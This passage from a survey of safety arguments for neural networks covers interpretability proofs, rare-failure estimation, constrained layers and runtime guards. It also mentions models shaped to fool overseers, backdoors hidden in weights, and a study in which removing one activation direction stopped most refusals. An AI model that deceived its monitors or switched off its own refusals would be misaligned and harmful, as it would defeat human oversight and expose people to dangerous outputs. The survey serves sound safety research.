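where L is the solution's average loss. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises complexity. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out a danger for safety: the simpler solution may not be the one the developers intended. Suppose the intended solution has a loss that is lower by 0.001 but a λ that is higher by 100. Bayesian learning then prefers the unintended solution until there are about 1.4 million examples. If both solutions fit the data equally well, it prefers the simpler one however many examples of the same kind the developers add. They would need different data, on which the two solutions disagree.

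Researchers have measured the local learning coefficient most convincingly in deep linear networks, where they can compare estimates with exact answers. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* covers such networks with up to 100 million weights. *Patterning* (2026) combines the coefficient with quantities called susceptibilities, which connect changes in the training data to changes in a network's internal structure. The aim is to choose data that produces the desired structure.

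Supporters of singular learning theory have larger ambitions for it. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares current AI to early steam engines, which engineers built before they understood the science needed to prevent disasters. Hoogland hopes the theory will help people interpret trained networks and select their training data, and could eventually allow precise control over what AI systems can do.

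Several gaps separate these hopes from a safety claim. The formula is not a theorem about ordinary training, which follows one path through the possible weights instead of assigning a probability to all of them, although *You Are What You Eat* cites evidence that similar effects occur anyway. For most large networks, nobody knows the true coefficient, so researchers can't check their estimates directly. And λ measures complexity, not harm, so a low value doesn't show whether a network has learned the intended solution. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) adds that inspecting the weights can't show this either, because a weight in such a model has no unique role.

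### Doubts about any theory of learning

Many researchers doubt that a useful theory of deep learning is possible, partly because decades of work have not produced one. Simon and colleagues reply that large neural networks became successful only recently, that far more people now study them, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. Another objection is that their solvable examples are far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues answer that a theory of one part can be useful, as µP was, before anyone has a theory of the whole.

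Another objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. They also argued that even if it did, the people who oversee AI systems would need a theory they can understand, unless they are willing to let the systems police themselves.

*Quick paper review*, a skeptical response posted on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained what experimenters already knew, and that engineers could have found µP by experiment or with simple heuristics. In a later post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the same author says that some of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks was more interesting than expected.

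Even the sympathetic researcher who wrote *Thoughts on learning mechanics* has yet to find a satisfying theory of data. This is a serious gap for safety because a law about a chatbot's behaviour has to cover prompts that nobody has tried, and its responses to them depend on what it learned from human writing. The equations of training are the same whether the data trains a model to refuse a dangerous request or to answer it.

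*Quick paper review* also objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms inside any particular network, so it can't serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. Simon and colleagues don't claim it can. They leave that work mainly to mechanistic interpretability, which they describe as the biology of deep learning, and hope their physics will provide precise definitions of what interpretability researchers look for.

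## Safety claims from explaining a network's internal mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which computations a trained network performs internally. Safety researchers hope to use it to write a description of a network's design after training it. Engineers could then trace a requirement to the parts that fulfil it, and use the description to argue that the network will also meet the requirement on inputs nobody has tried. It would matter much less that nobody designed the weights, just as a clock repairer can work out what a gear does without meeting the clockmaker.

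A description of a network's internal mechanisms can support a safety claim only if it matches the network closely and leaves out nothing that could cause the harm in question. Researchers have nearly achieved this for networks that do one simple arithmetic task. In language models, they can show that particular mechanisms exist but cannot yet rule out dangerous ones.

### Features, circuits and replacement networks

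For a given input, each unit in a network outputs a number, its activation. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead of interpreting units one at a time. A feature is a pattern of activation across many units that corresponds to one thing in the input. A layer can represent more features than it has units, as long as only a few are present at once.

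Take a layer that outputs two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Suppose that a stop sign adds (1, 0) to them, snow adds (0, 1) and darkness adds (−1, −1). A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts activations into a longer list of feature scores, most of them zero, and back again. Here it could work as follows:

1. Compute three scores: stop = ReLU(h₁), snow = ReLU(h₂) and dark = ReLU(−h₁).
2. Rebuild the activations as stop × (1, 0) + snow × (0, 1) + dark × (−1, −1).

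The autoencoder reproduces the activations exactly when only one feature is present. But a stop sign in the dark gives the activations (0, −1), for which all three scores are zero, so the autoencoder misses both features and outputs (0, 0).

Researchers train the autoencoder with a penalty that keeps most scores at zero, and it may have many thousands of features. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it stands in for the layer's calculation. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, class both as interpretable replacement networks. They point out that researchers' reports of what is going on inside a language model often describe the replacement network instead.

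A circuit is a set of components that carries out a particular task. In a transformer, the components are often attention heads, which take weighted averages of information from different tokens. To test a proposed circuit, researchers overwrite the activations of some components and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how an explanation can lead to a guarantee. They trained a very small transformer to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They did this 151 times from different random starting weights, and the resulting networks were right on average for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. All of them had learned much the same method:

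1. The network's one attention head gives each number a share of its attention, and the share is about 3.4 times larger for each step up in the number.
2. The head copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their shares.

For the input 5, 61, 62, 63, 63 gets about 73% of the attention, so the network answers 63. An engineer can trace the requirement "output the largest number" to these two operations, although such tracing seemed impossible for trained weights.

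The explanation is only approximate, though. The order of the numbers has a slight effect, for example, and so does a second path that bypasses the head. A proof has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out, so Gross and colleagues assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt accuracy most. They wrote 102 proof methods that rely on the explanation to different degrees. Four of them give these averages:

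| Method | Arithmetic operations | Numbers left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the network in bulk | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, but bound each part separately | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

(The third column counts how many numbers somebody would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully.)

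The second method uses the fact that the head takes an average. For the input 3, 9, 50, 20, the effect of having both 3 and 9 lies between the effects of having only one or the other. So if the network is right on every list that ends in 20, has 50 as its largest number and contains at most one of 3 and 9, it is right on the original list too. The proof then has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four.

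The third method avoids even those combinations by taking the worst case over many small numbers at once. The fourth row shows how much this can lose. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 whenever another contributes 0, and the other way round. The total is always 10, but adding the minimum of each part gives 0. Gross and colleagues recover much of the loss by moving the average of one part over to the other before taking minimums. Interval bounds failed on the earlier two-unit network because they also treated each part separately.

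The guaranteed failure rate is the important figure for a safety claim. The network fails on 0.08% of inputs, but the second proof guarantees only that it fails on at most 4.7%, and the third that it fails on at most 30%. The proofs are still a strict test of the explanation, because a plausible account of the weights can't improve the bound unless it is also accurate. Networks that matched the description of the attention head more closely tended to get tighter guarantees from a proof of the same length.

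Nobody needs a short proof for this network, because a computer can run all 16.8 million inputs. But a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts, so a feasible proof has to skip nearly all of them. Gross and colleagues found one obstacle to such a proof even in their tiny network. When they simplified each table of weights that the head multiplies together, the individual errors were small, but their worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

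### Addition on a clock, and proofs from crosscoders

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a layer of ReLU units. The network it studies adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles around a circle. They knew the inputs and outputs of the layer of 512 ReLU units, but not how the layer computed the outputs from the inputs.

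Yip and colleagues found that each unit computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the layer adds the rectangles up. This is numerical integration, and the integral it approximates is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a handful of frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

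Yip and colleagues proved from the weights alone that the layer's error in this calculation is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency. The measured error is 3% to 5%. The bound is loose because nobody has found an efficient way to calculate how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

The work also found a gap in the earlier account of these networks. According to that account, the scores should have shrunk for certain differences between a and b, but a formula without this weakness fitted the real scores better. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a second, weaker frequency in each unit, which compensates where the main method does badly. The earlier account had this gap even though the network is one of the most closely studied in the field and has only 3,481 possible inputs.

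Researchers can't write proofs like these by hand for every network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that uses a single list of features for many layers. The proof works through the network one layer at a time. If ε is the largest possible gap between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, then

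ε at this layer ≤ K × (ε at the previous layer) + new error at this layer,

where K limits how much the layer can enlarge a difference in its input. If K were 2 in each of GPT-3's 96 layers, a gap in the first layer could grow by a factor of about 8 × 10²⁸. In a real network many errors cancel or fade, but this proof has no information about which ones do.

Part of the new error comes from features that interact inside a unit, as the stop sign and the darkness did. The researchers therefore penalized such interactions when training crosscoders on a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories. On average, the largest feature's share of a unit's input rose from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder rebuilt the activations almost as well as before. The resulting bounds are informative within a single layer of ReLU units but vacuous for the whole model.

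### Estimating rare failures without sampling

These proofs give loose bounds because they assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing that assumption with a reasonable guess about how the errors combine. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made such estimates the focus of its main research programme. It aims to predict from a network's weights how often the network will do something catastrophic, more accurately than by running it on random inputs.

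The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If someone can establish from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. Sandia's designers rely on the same multiplication, but they build in the independence, while ARC would have to find it in trained weights.

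ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as unreadable, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. This avoids the problem that a network may be too complicated for anyone to describe. But reviewers would have no readable description of the design to criticise, so people would have to justify trusting the algorithm.

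The method ARC has developed furthest, cumulant propagation, calculates how the inputs' statistics change from layer to layer. The two-unit network from earlier, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂, shows the idea. Let each input be an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2.
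2. The average of ReLU applied to such a number is 1/√π, or about 0.564.
3. The same is true of x₂ − x₁, so the average of y is about 1.128.

This calculation did not require running the network. A deeper network is harder to analyze this way because its units' values become correlated. In this example, h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, and a later layer's output might depend on that. The method therefore tracks how pairs of units vary together, then groups of three or more, and the computation required grows rapidly.

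Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this on networks with 256 units per layer and random weights. With two hidden layers, their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of computation. With four layers, the factor was 10 to 100, and with eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

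The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output of a four-layer network exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. Their typical error stayed below 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. The same number of sample runs would almost always have produced no such event, giving an estimated rate of zero.

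But the method's accuracy is an average over random networks, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. Training also moves the weights away from randomness in ways the method doesn't model. In a post about the paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers compare the result to the base case of a proof by induction. They expect the inductive step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder. They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

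ARC has since run a public contest to beat sampling on much deeper networks. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes one entry, which carries estimates through all 32 layers with a learned correction.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists several other parts of the programme that are still missing: a way to detect the structure that training adds, a way to handle real inputs instead of random ones, and a mathematical definition of good behaviour. On the first, it reports that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

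### Does the explanation match the network?

An explanation that fits a few inputs may fail on others. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to rule this out within a chosen region of inputs. They join the full network and the circuit proposed to explain it into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a stated amount for every input in the region. Using α,β-CROWN on image networks, they found that circuits identified from samples could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to the input. Their own circuits are proven to match the network within the stated amount, but only for regions and networks that current verifiers can handle.

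Proving that a circuit matches a network does not prove that it is the only correct explanation. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines the outputs of six parts by "exclusive or", which gives 1 when two values differ and 0 when they agree. The result always equals x₂. One circuit is the first part alone, which outputs x₂. Another combines the second part, which outputs x₁, with the fourth, which outputs "x₁ exclusive or x₂", and this also gives x₂. Both circuits agree with the network on every input, so a reviewer who has read about only one has not learned about the other.

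Ladner and Althoff tested whether replacement networks give a stable reading when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. In their illustration, a request to culture a pathogen activates features for the laboratory sense of "culture". After a small rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, so a program that screens requests by their features would let the reworded request through.

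They compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording, for nine sets of replacement networks covering five families of open models. Replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 in place, averaged over a model's layers. Replacing every content word left about 6 to 15. In the worst-affected layer, seven of the nine sets kept fewer than half. These figures come from particular rewordings, and other rewordings might displace more features. For one layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff calculated that only two or three of the 20 features would provably survive any change within a region around the text.

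Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym swaps, so a changed feature may correctly reflect a changed calculation. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bounded the difference between the replacement and the layer it describes. The difference was substantial throughout GPT-2 and grew in later layers. For one autoencoder, training with verification in mind reduced the proved bound by about 90%.

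That makes the replacement more faithful, but Ladner and Althoff caution that it may still be incomplete, because too short a list of features may leave out an unsafe one. Their guarantees also cover each layer separately. They chose each layer's region from sampled activations, and for at least one layer of GPT-2, that region was about five times too small to connect with the layers around it.

### Proving that a mechanism exists, or that none does

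In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out how many experiments a claim about a mechanism requires. In a typical experiment, they ran a language model on two prompts that call for different answers, then copied the outputs of a few attention heads from the second run into the first. If the model switches to the second prompt's answer, those heads carry the information that determines the answer.

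The expected number of experiments needed to establish such a claim is at least

ln(1/α) / D*,

where α is the permitted chance of error. D* measures how well one experiment distinguishes the real network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a set of heads switches the answer more than 90% of the time. If its true rate is 95%, D* is about 0.017, and 95% confidence takes at least 180 experiments. If the true rate is 91%, it takes at least 5,200. When two networks give the same outputs but work differently inside, and an engineer can see only the outputs, D* is zero and no number of experiments is enough.

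He and colleagues tested the theory on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. They registered 223 claims in advance, each stating that a certain number of heads is sufficient for a task, and established 220 of them using 32 to 45,000 experiments for each. The common practice of estimating a circuit's success rate from a batch of prompts is much less reliable. With 100 prompts, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time.

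The audits also found that equally accurate models can work differently. Three models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three. Versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights could also need different numbers of heads. Gross and colleagues' explanation held for all 151 of their networks, but developers of a language model can't assume that an explanation will still hold after retraining, even if every test score stays the same.

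One example can show that three heads are enough, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. He and colleagues ran about 1,000 experiments per model to rule out single heads and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out pairs, because the models had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs. The same models have between 6 and 32 million sets of three.

Safety depends on ruling out harmful mechanisms. Developers of a chatbot want to know that nothing inside it will produce a nerve-agent recipe, which is the innocuity requirement from software assurance applied to a trained network. This is much harder than ruling out pairs of attention heads, because the mechanism could involve any part of the network, nobody knows in advance what it would look like, and an attacker chooses the prompts. The certificates from He and colleagues, by contrast, apply to prompts drawn at random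 from a fixed source, with up to a 5% chance of error.

Their study of refusals illustrates the difference. In five of the models, they established that removing a single direction from the activations (in effect, one feature) stops the model from refusing most harmful requests. The share refused fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%, and each claim took no more than 200 queries to establish. A developer learns from this that the safeguard depends on something easy to remove. But even with the direction in place, the models failed to refuse 9–35% of the harmful requests, and finding the mechanism behind the refusals doesn't reveal what produced those answers.

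An explanation can rule out hidden mechanisms if it comes with a bound on how much the parts it leaves out can affect the network's output. Gross and colleagues prove such bounds by assuming that the unexplained parts behave as badly as possible. A proof that a network is at least 95.3% accurate therefore also proves that no overlooked mechanism causes errors on more than 4.7% of inputs. The same reasoning would work for a chatbot, but the possible effect of the unexplained parts would have to be very small, and current bounds for whole language models are too loose to guarantee anything.

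Under widely held cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviours in a network that no efficient inspection of the finished weights would reveal. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to record structure in the network as it forms during training. This could help developers who control the whole training run, but not people who download a finished model.

### Whether to keep aiming for a full explanation

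In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. According to Lindsey, such tools are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

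This is a sensible choice for a company that has to supervise models now. A monitor can be useful without explaining everything, since people can act on each problem it catches. But nobody can derive its miss rate from first principles, so developers have to measure it on examples, with the usual limits of testing.

*Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's new executive director, argues for continuing. It estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and argues that somebody should prepare an alternative. ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which the director considers very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second, which the director gives less than even odds, is that explaining what a network does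 is not much harder than training it. The director puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

The history of mathematics supports the second bet less strongly than the first, because mathematicians can drop problems that resist explanation, whereas a safety claim about a chatbot has to cover whatever training produced. However, if ARC's approach doesn't work, its director expects a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which is an advantage in a research programme.

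Even if ARC succeeded in explaining a model's internal mechanisms, it would still need data on how people use the model. How often a chatbot causes harm depends partly on what people ask it, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that users' requests cannot be deduced from the weights. ARC would learn about these requests from samples and reserve its stricter methods for the model, because training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, while nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. This reasoning is weaker for attackers, who choose their prompts to get past the safeguards, than for ordinary users.

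## Building the safety property in, inside or around the network

Explaining a network's internal mechanisms means reconstructing a design that nobody wrote down. Developers can instead accept that the weights have no design intent and base the safety argument on something people did design. This can be the network's structure, which people choose before training, or a simpler component, called a guard, that limits what the network can cause. Either way, the aim is a proof that holds whatever the weights turn out to be.

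### Properties that hold for any weights

Take the car that follows another at closing speed v with a gap of d. It should never brake less hard because the gap has shrunk or the closing speed has risen. A monotonic network is certain to obey this rule. Its inputs are v and −d, which both rise as the danger rises, and each unit in its first layer computes

h = ReLU(w₁v + w₂(−d) + c), with w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0,

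where c is a constant that training also sets. The proof is short:

1. Raising an input cannot lower the total, because no weight is negative.
2. ReLU never turns a larger number into a smaller one, so no unit's output falls.
3. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the braking command cannot fall either.

Developers can keep the weights from going negative by storing a number p for each one and using p² as the weight. If training moves p from 0.5 to −0.3, the weight goes from 0.25 to 0.09. The square of a real number is never negative, so the guarantee holds for any training data, loss or number of steps, however much the network is retrained.

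Monotonicity also makes a single test far more informative. If the network brakes fully when the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed is 15 metres per second, it brakes fully at every smaller gap and higher closing speed. Engineers can extend test results to untested cases in this way for bridges, but not for most software.

But monotonicity doesn't make a network good at its job, because a network that never brakes is monotonic too. The restriction also rules out any relationship that rises and then falls, such as the benefit of a drug as the dose increases. If the network uses only ReLU units, non-negative weights also limit it to functions that curve upwards or stay straight, so the braking command could not level off at the brakes' maximum. Developers can fix this by adding units whose output rises and then flattens. The restriction remains unsuitable for photographs, where a brighter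 pixel may make a stop sign more likely in one place and less likely in another.

A projection layer, which limits the output directly, can go on the end of almost any network. Suppose an output y, a list of numbers, is safe if a·y ≤ b. (The product a·y multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) The layer replaces y with

y* = y − [max(0, a·y − b) / (a·a)] a.

The layer leaves a safe output unchanged and subtracts just enough from an unsafe one to make a·y* equal to b. If two motors may draw at most 10 units of power between them and the network outputs 8 and 6, the layer subtracts 2 from each and sends 6 and 4.

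The limit can change with the situation. The earlier proof that a car never hits the one ahead needed a verifier to check the network's choice in every safe state. In that example, a car 11.2 metres behind the other and closing at 10 metres per second must keep its acceleration below about 0.97 m/s². A final layer that caps the commanded acceleration just below the current limit makes the verifier unnecessary, because every network with that layer makes an acceptable choice.

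Developers often add a penalty for unsafe outputs to the loss instead, but *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) notes that a penalty does not guarantee that the network obeys the limit. That paper uses a layer from *HardNet* (2024) that enforces several linear limits at once. *HardNet* also proves that the layer preserves universal approximation, so a large enough network can still approximate a target function that obeys the limits as closely as desired. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) proves a similar result for convex limits, under which any point between two safe points is also safe.

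So in principle these layers reduce accuracy only a little, although the theorems don't guarantee that training will find the good function. The main loss is in generality, because the safe set isn't always convex. If a tree stands straight ahead, steering left or right is safe, but the average of the two is not. The layer also needs a formula for the limit and correct values for its inputs. If another network estimates d from a camera image and gets it wrong, the layer enforces the wrong limit.

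### Taking little or no credit for the network

Bloomfield and Rushby put the safety argument outside the network. They distinguish a trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to assure the learned component itself, from a dependability perspective, in which developers trust it as little as possible and surround it with guards. In the pure form of the dependability perspective, the safety argument does not rely on the network at all. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards that end of the spectrum, and compare the approach to older methods for using bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

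*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) directly answers the design-intent objection. It accepts that engineers cannot trace anything in a learned component to a requirement. The component may contain surprises, but engineers can design the surrounding system so that they do not affect safety. Engineers then have to show innocuity only for the whole system.

Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, demonstrated this with a network that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's position by other means: satellite navigation, conventional image processing and measurements of acceleration. A selector uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence, and the system can slow or halt the aircraft. The team deliberately trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The network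 performed badly, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Afternoon light cannot disturb a satellite signal, so there was a physical reason to expect that the monitor would not fail along with the network.

### A guard on a fighter jet

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an early success with a human pilot, instead of a network, at the controls. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

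Such a guard has to act while the system can still avoid breaking a limit. Engineers use the term "safe set" for the states where this is still possible, like the safe states in the braking proof.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flight tests of a guard that works out the safe set as it flies:

1. The designers write a function h of the aircraft's state that is zero or more whenever the aircraft is within its limits. For a minimum altitude of 18,700 feet, h is the altitude minus 18,700.
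2. They choose a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn.
3. In flight, the guard simulates what would happen if the backup started now. The margin m is the smallest value of h along the simulated path. (The path must also end in a state that the backup can keep safe indefinitely, and m is negative if it doesn't.)
4. The guard sends the aircraft a blend of two commands, (1 − λ) × the pilot's + λ × the backup's, where λ = e^(−βm) for a positive margin and 1 otherwise. The constant β sets how early the guard steps in.

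The backup contributes 5% of the command when βm is 3, 90% when βm is 0.1, and all of it at zero margin. Since the backup keeps the aircraft within its limits from any state with zero margin, an aircraft that starts in the safe set never leaves it. The proof holds for any pilot, provided the commands meet a technical condition on how abruptly they change with the aircraft's state.

The team flew the system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test points, a pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and g-force. The guard kept the jet within its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace, but made it bob up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The g-force exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the designers' model of the aircraft's controls was too simple. Singletary and colleagues still count all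 14 test points as successes.

As a statistical test, 14 trials without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in five. The case for the guard rests on the theorem, and the flights tested whether the designers' model was close enough to the real aircraft. The model was slightly inaccurate for g-force, an error that a safety margin could correct.

These flights supervised a human, but the proof doesn't depend on where the commands come from, and a pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a bad network. Machine-learning software has flown the same aircraft, according to Edwards Air Force Base. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a case study in which neural networks control groups of F-16s. The networks sometimes give unsafe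 commands, but the guarded system provably avoids collisions. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the guard can also return control to the network after an intervention and retrain it to be safer.

Some guards replace the network's command with the closest safe one, which in effect moves the projection layer outside the network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test with such a guard, in which a network would fly one aircraft into formation with another. The guard limits how fast the aircraft may approach a boundary, and the limit tightens as the aircraft gets closer. With a limit of half the remaining distance per second, for example, an aircraft 100 metres away could close at up to 50 metres per second, and one 10 metres away at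 only 5. The test aircraft would also have its own automatic cut-outs, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

The proof for a guard also holds after retraining, because it doesn't depend on the network. But Hobbs, Mote and colleagues caution that a guard should add to confidence in the network, not replace it.

### Why two failure rates rarely multiply

If a network and its guard each fail once in 1,000 demands, multiplying the two rates, as Sandia's weapon designers did, gives a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per demand. As with weapons, this calculation is valid only if the failures are independent.

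Now suppose that 1% of demands are hard, perhaps because of fog. The network and the guard each fail independently on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the others. Each still fails once in 1,000 demands overall, but both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of demands, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ given by multiplying their overall failure rates. This happens because the same demands are hard for both components, even if they share no parts and don't influence each other.

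In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using ordinary software, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. In a million tests, six programs never failed and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But joint failures were much more common than independence would predict, and on some tests eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at such low rates, the chance of even one such test would have been below one in a billion.

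Knight and Leveson suspected that people working separately still make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. The students also named similar parts as the hardest. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that the question is topical again because language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program.

The experiment did not involve neural networks, so it cannot show how strongly a network's failures correlate with those of its guard. There is reason to expect a strong correlation if the guard is another network trained on similar data, since both would have seen few examples of the same rare situations. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi. They doubt that any test set included such a case.

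Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of different perception systems are generally more reliable than the individual systems, but it is hard to show how much a particular combination gains. By the usual rule, confirming a joint failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials of the two components together. Engineers had hoped to avoid those trials by multiplying the components' separate failure rates.

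### The probability that a guard is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is valid. It requires a guard so simple that it might have no dangerous faults at all. They call such a guard "possibly perfect", and they use the probability that it is imperfect instead of its failure rate. The argument has four steps:

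1. The system fails only if the network and the guard both fail on the same demand.
2. A guard without faults never fails, so the system can fail only if the guard is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect guard fails every time the network does.
4. Whether the guard is imperfect was settled when engineers finished building it, so it doesn't depend on which demand arrives. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the network's failure rate times the probability that the guard is imperfect.

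The idea came from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly claim that its design had no faults.

For a network that fails once in 1,000 demands, different guards give these results:

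| Guard | Probability that both fail on a demand |
|---|---|
| Fails once in 1,000, independently of the network | 10⁻⁶ |
| Fails once in 1,000, on the same hard 1% of demands as in the fog example | 10⁻⁴ |
| Fails on exactly the demands that defeat the network | 10⁻³ |
| 95% likely to be perfect | at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99.9% likely to be perfect | at most 10⁻⁶ |

Confidence of 99.9% that a component has no dangerous faults is a demanding requirement, even for a simple one. The resulting figure of one in a million also differs from a failure rate, because it combines a 99.9% chance that the guard catches every network failure with a 0.1% chance that it has a dangerous fault. In the worst case, a faulty guard would let every network failure through, and the system would fail once in 1,000 demands.

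An assessor also doesn't know either number exactly, and the errors in the two estimates may be correlated. For example, an assessor who might have misunderstood the hazards could think it equally likely that both numbers are 0.0001 or that both are 0.0019. Each number then averages 0.001, but their product averages about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, nearly twice the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the averages. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses the general problem of dependence in such systems.

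The argument also needs a guard that isn't learned. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that a learned model for any real-world task could be possibly perfect, because failures are too easy to find. The multiplication also covers only missed dangers. Littlewood and Rushby analyse false alarms separately, because adding a guard can make them more common. A needless reactor shutdown loses money, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason can cause a crash.

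### When the guard has to recognise what it sees

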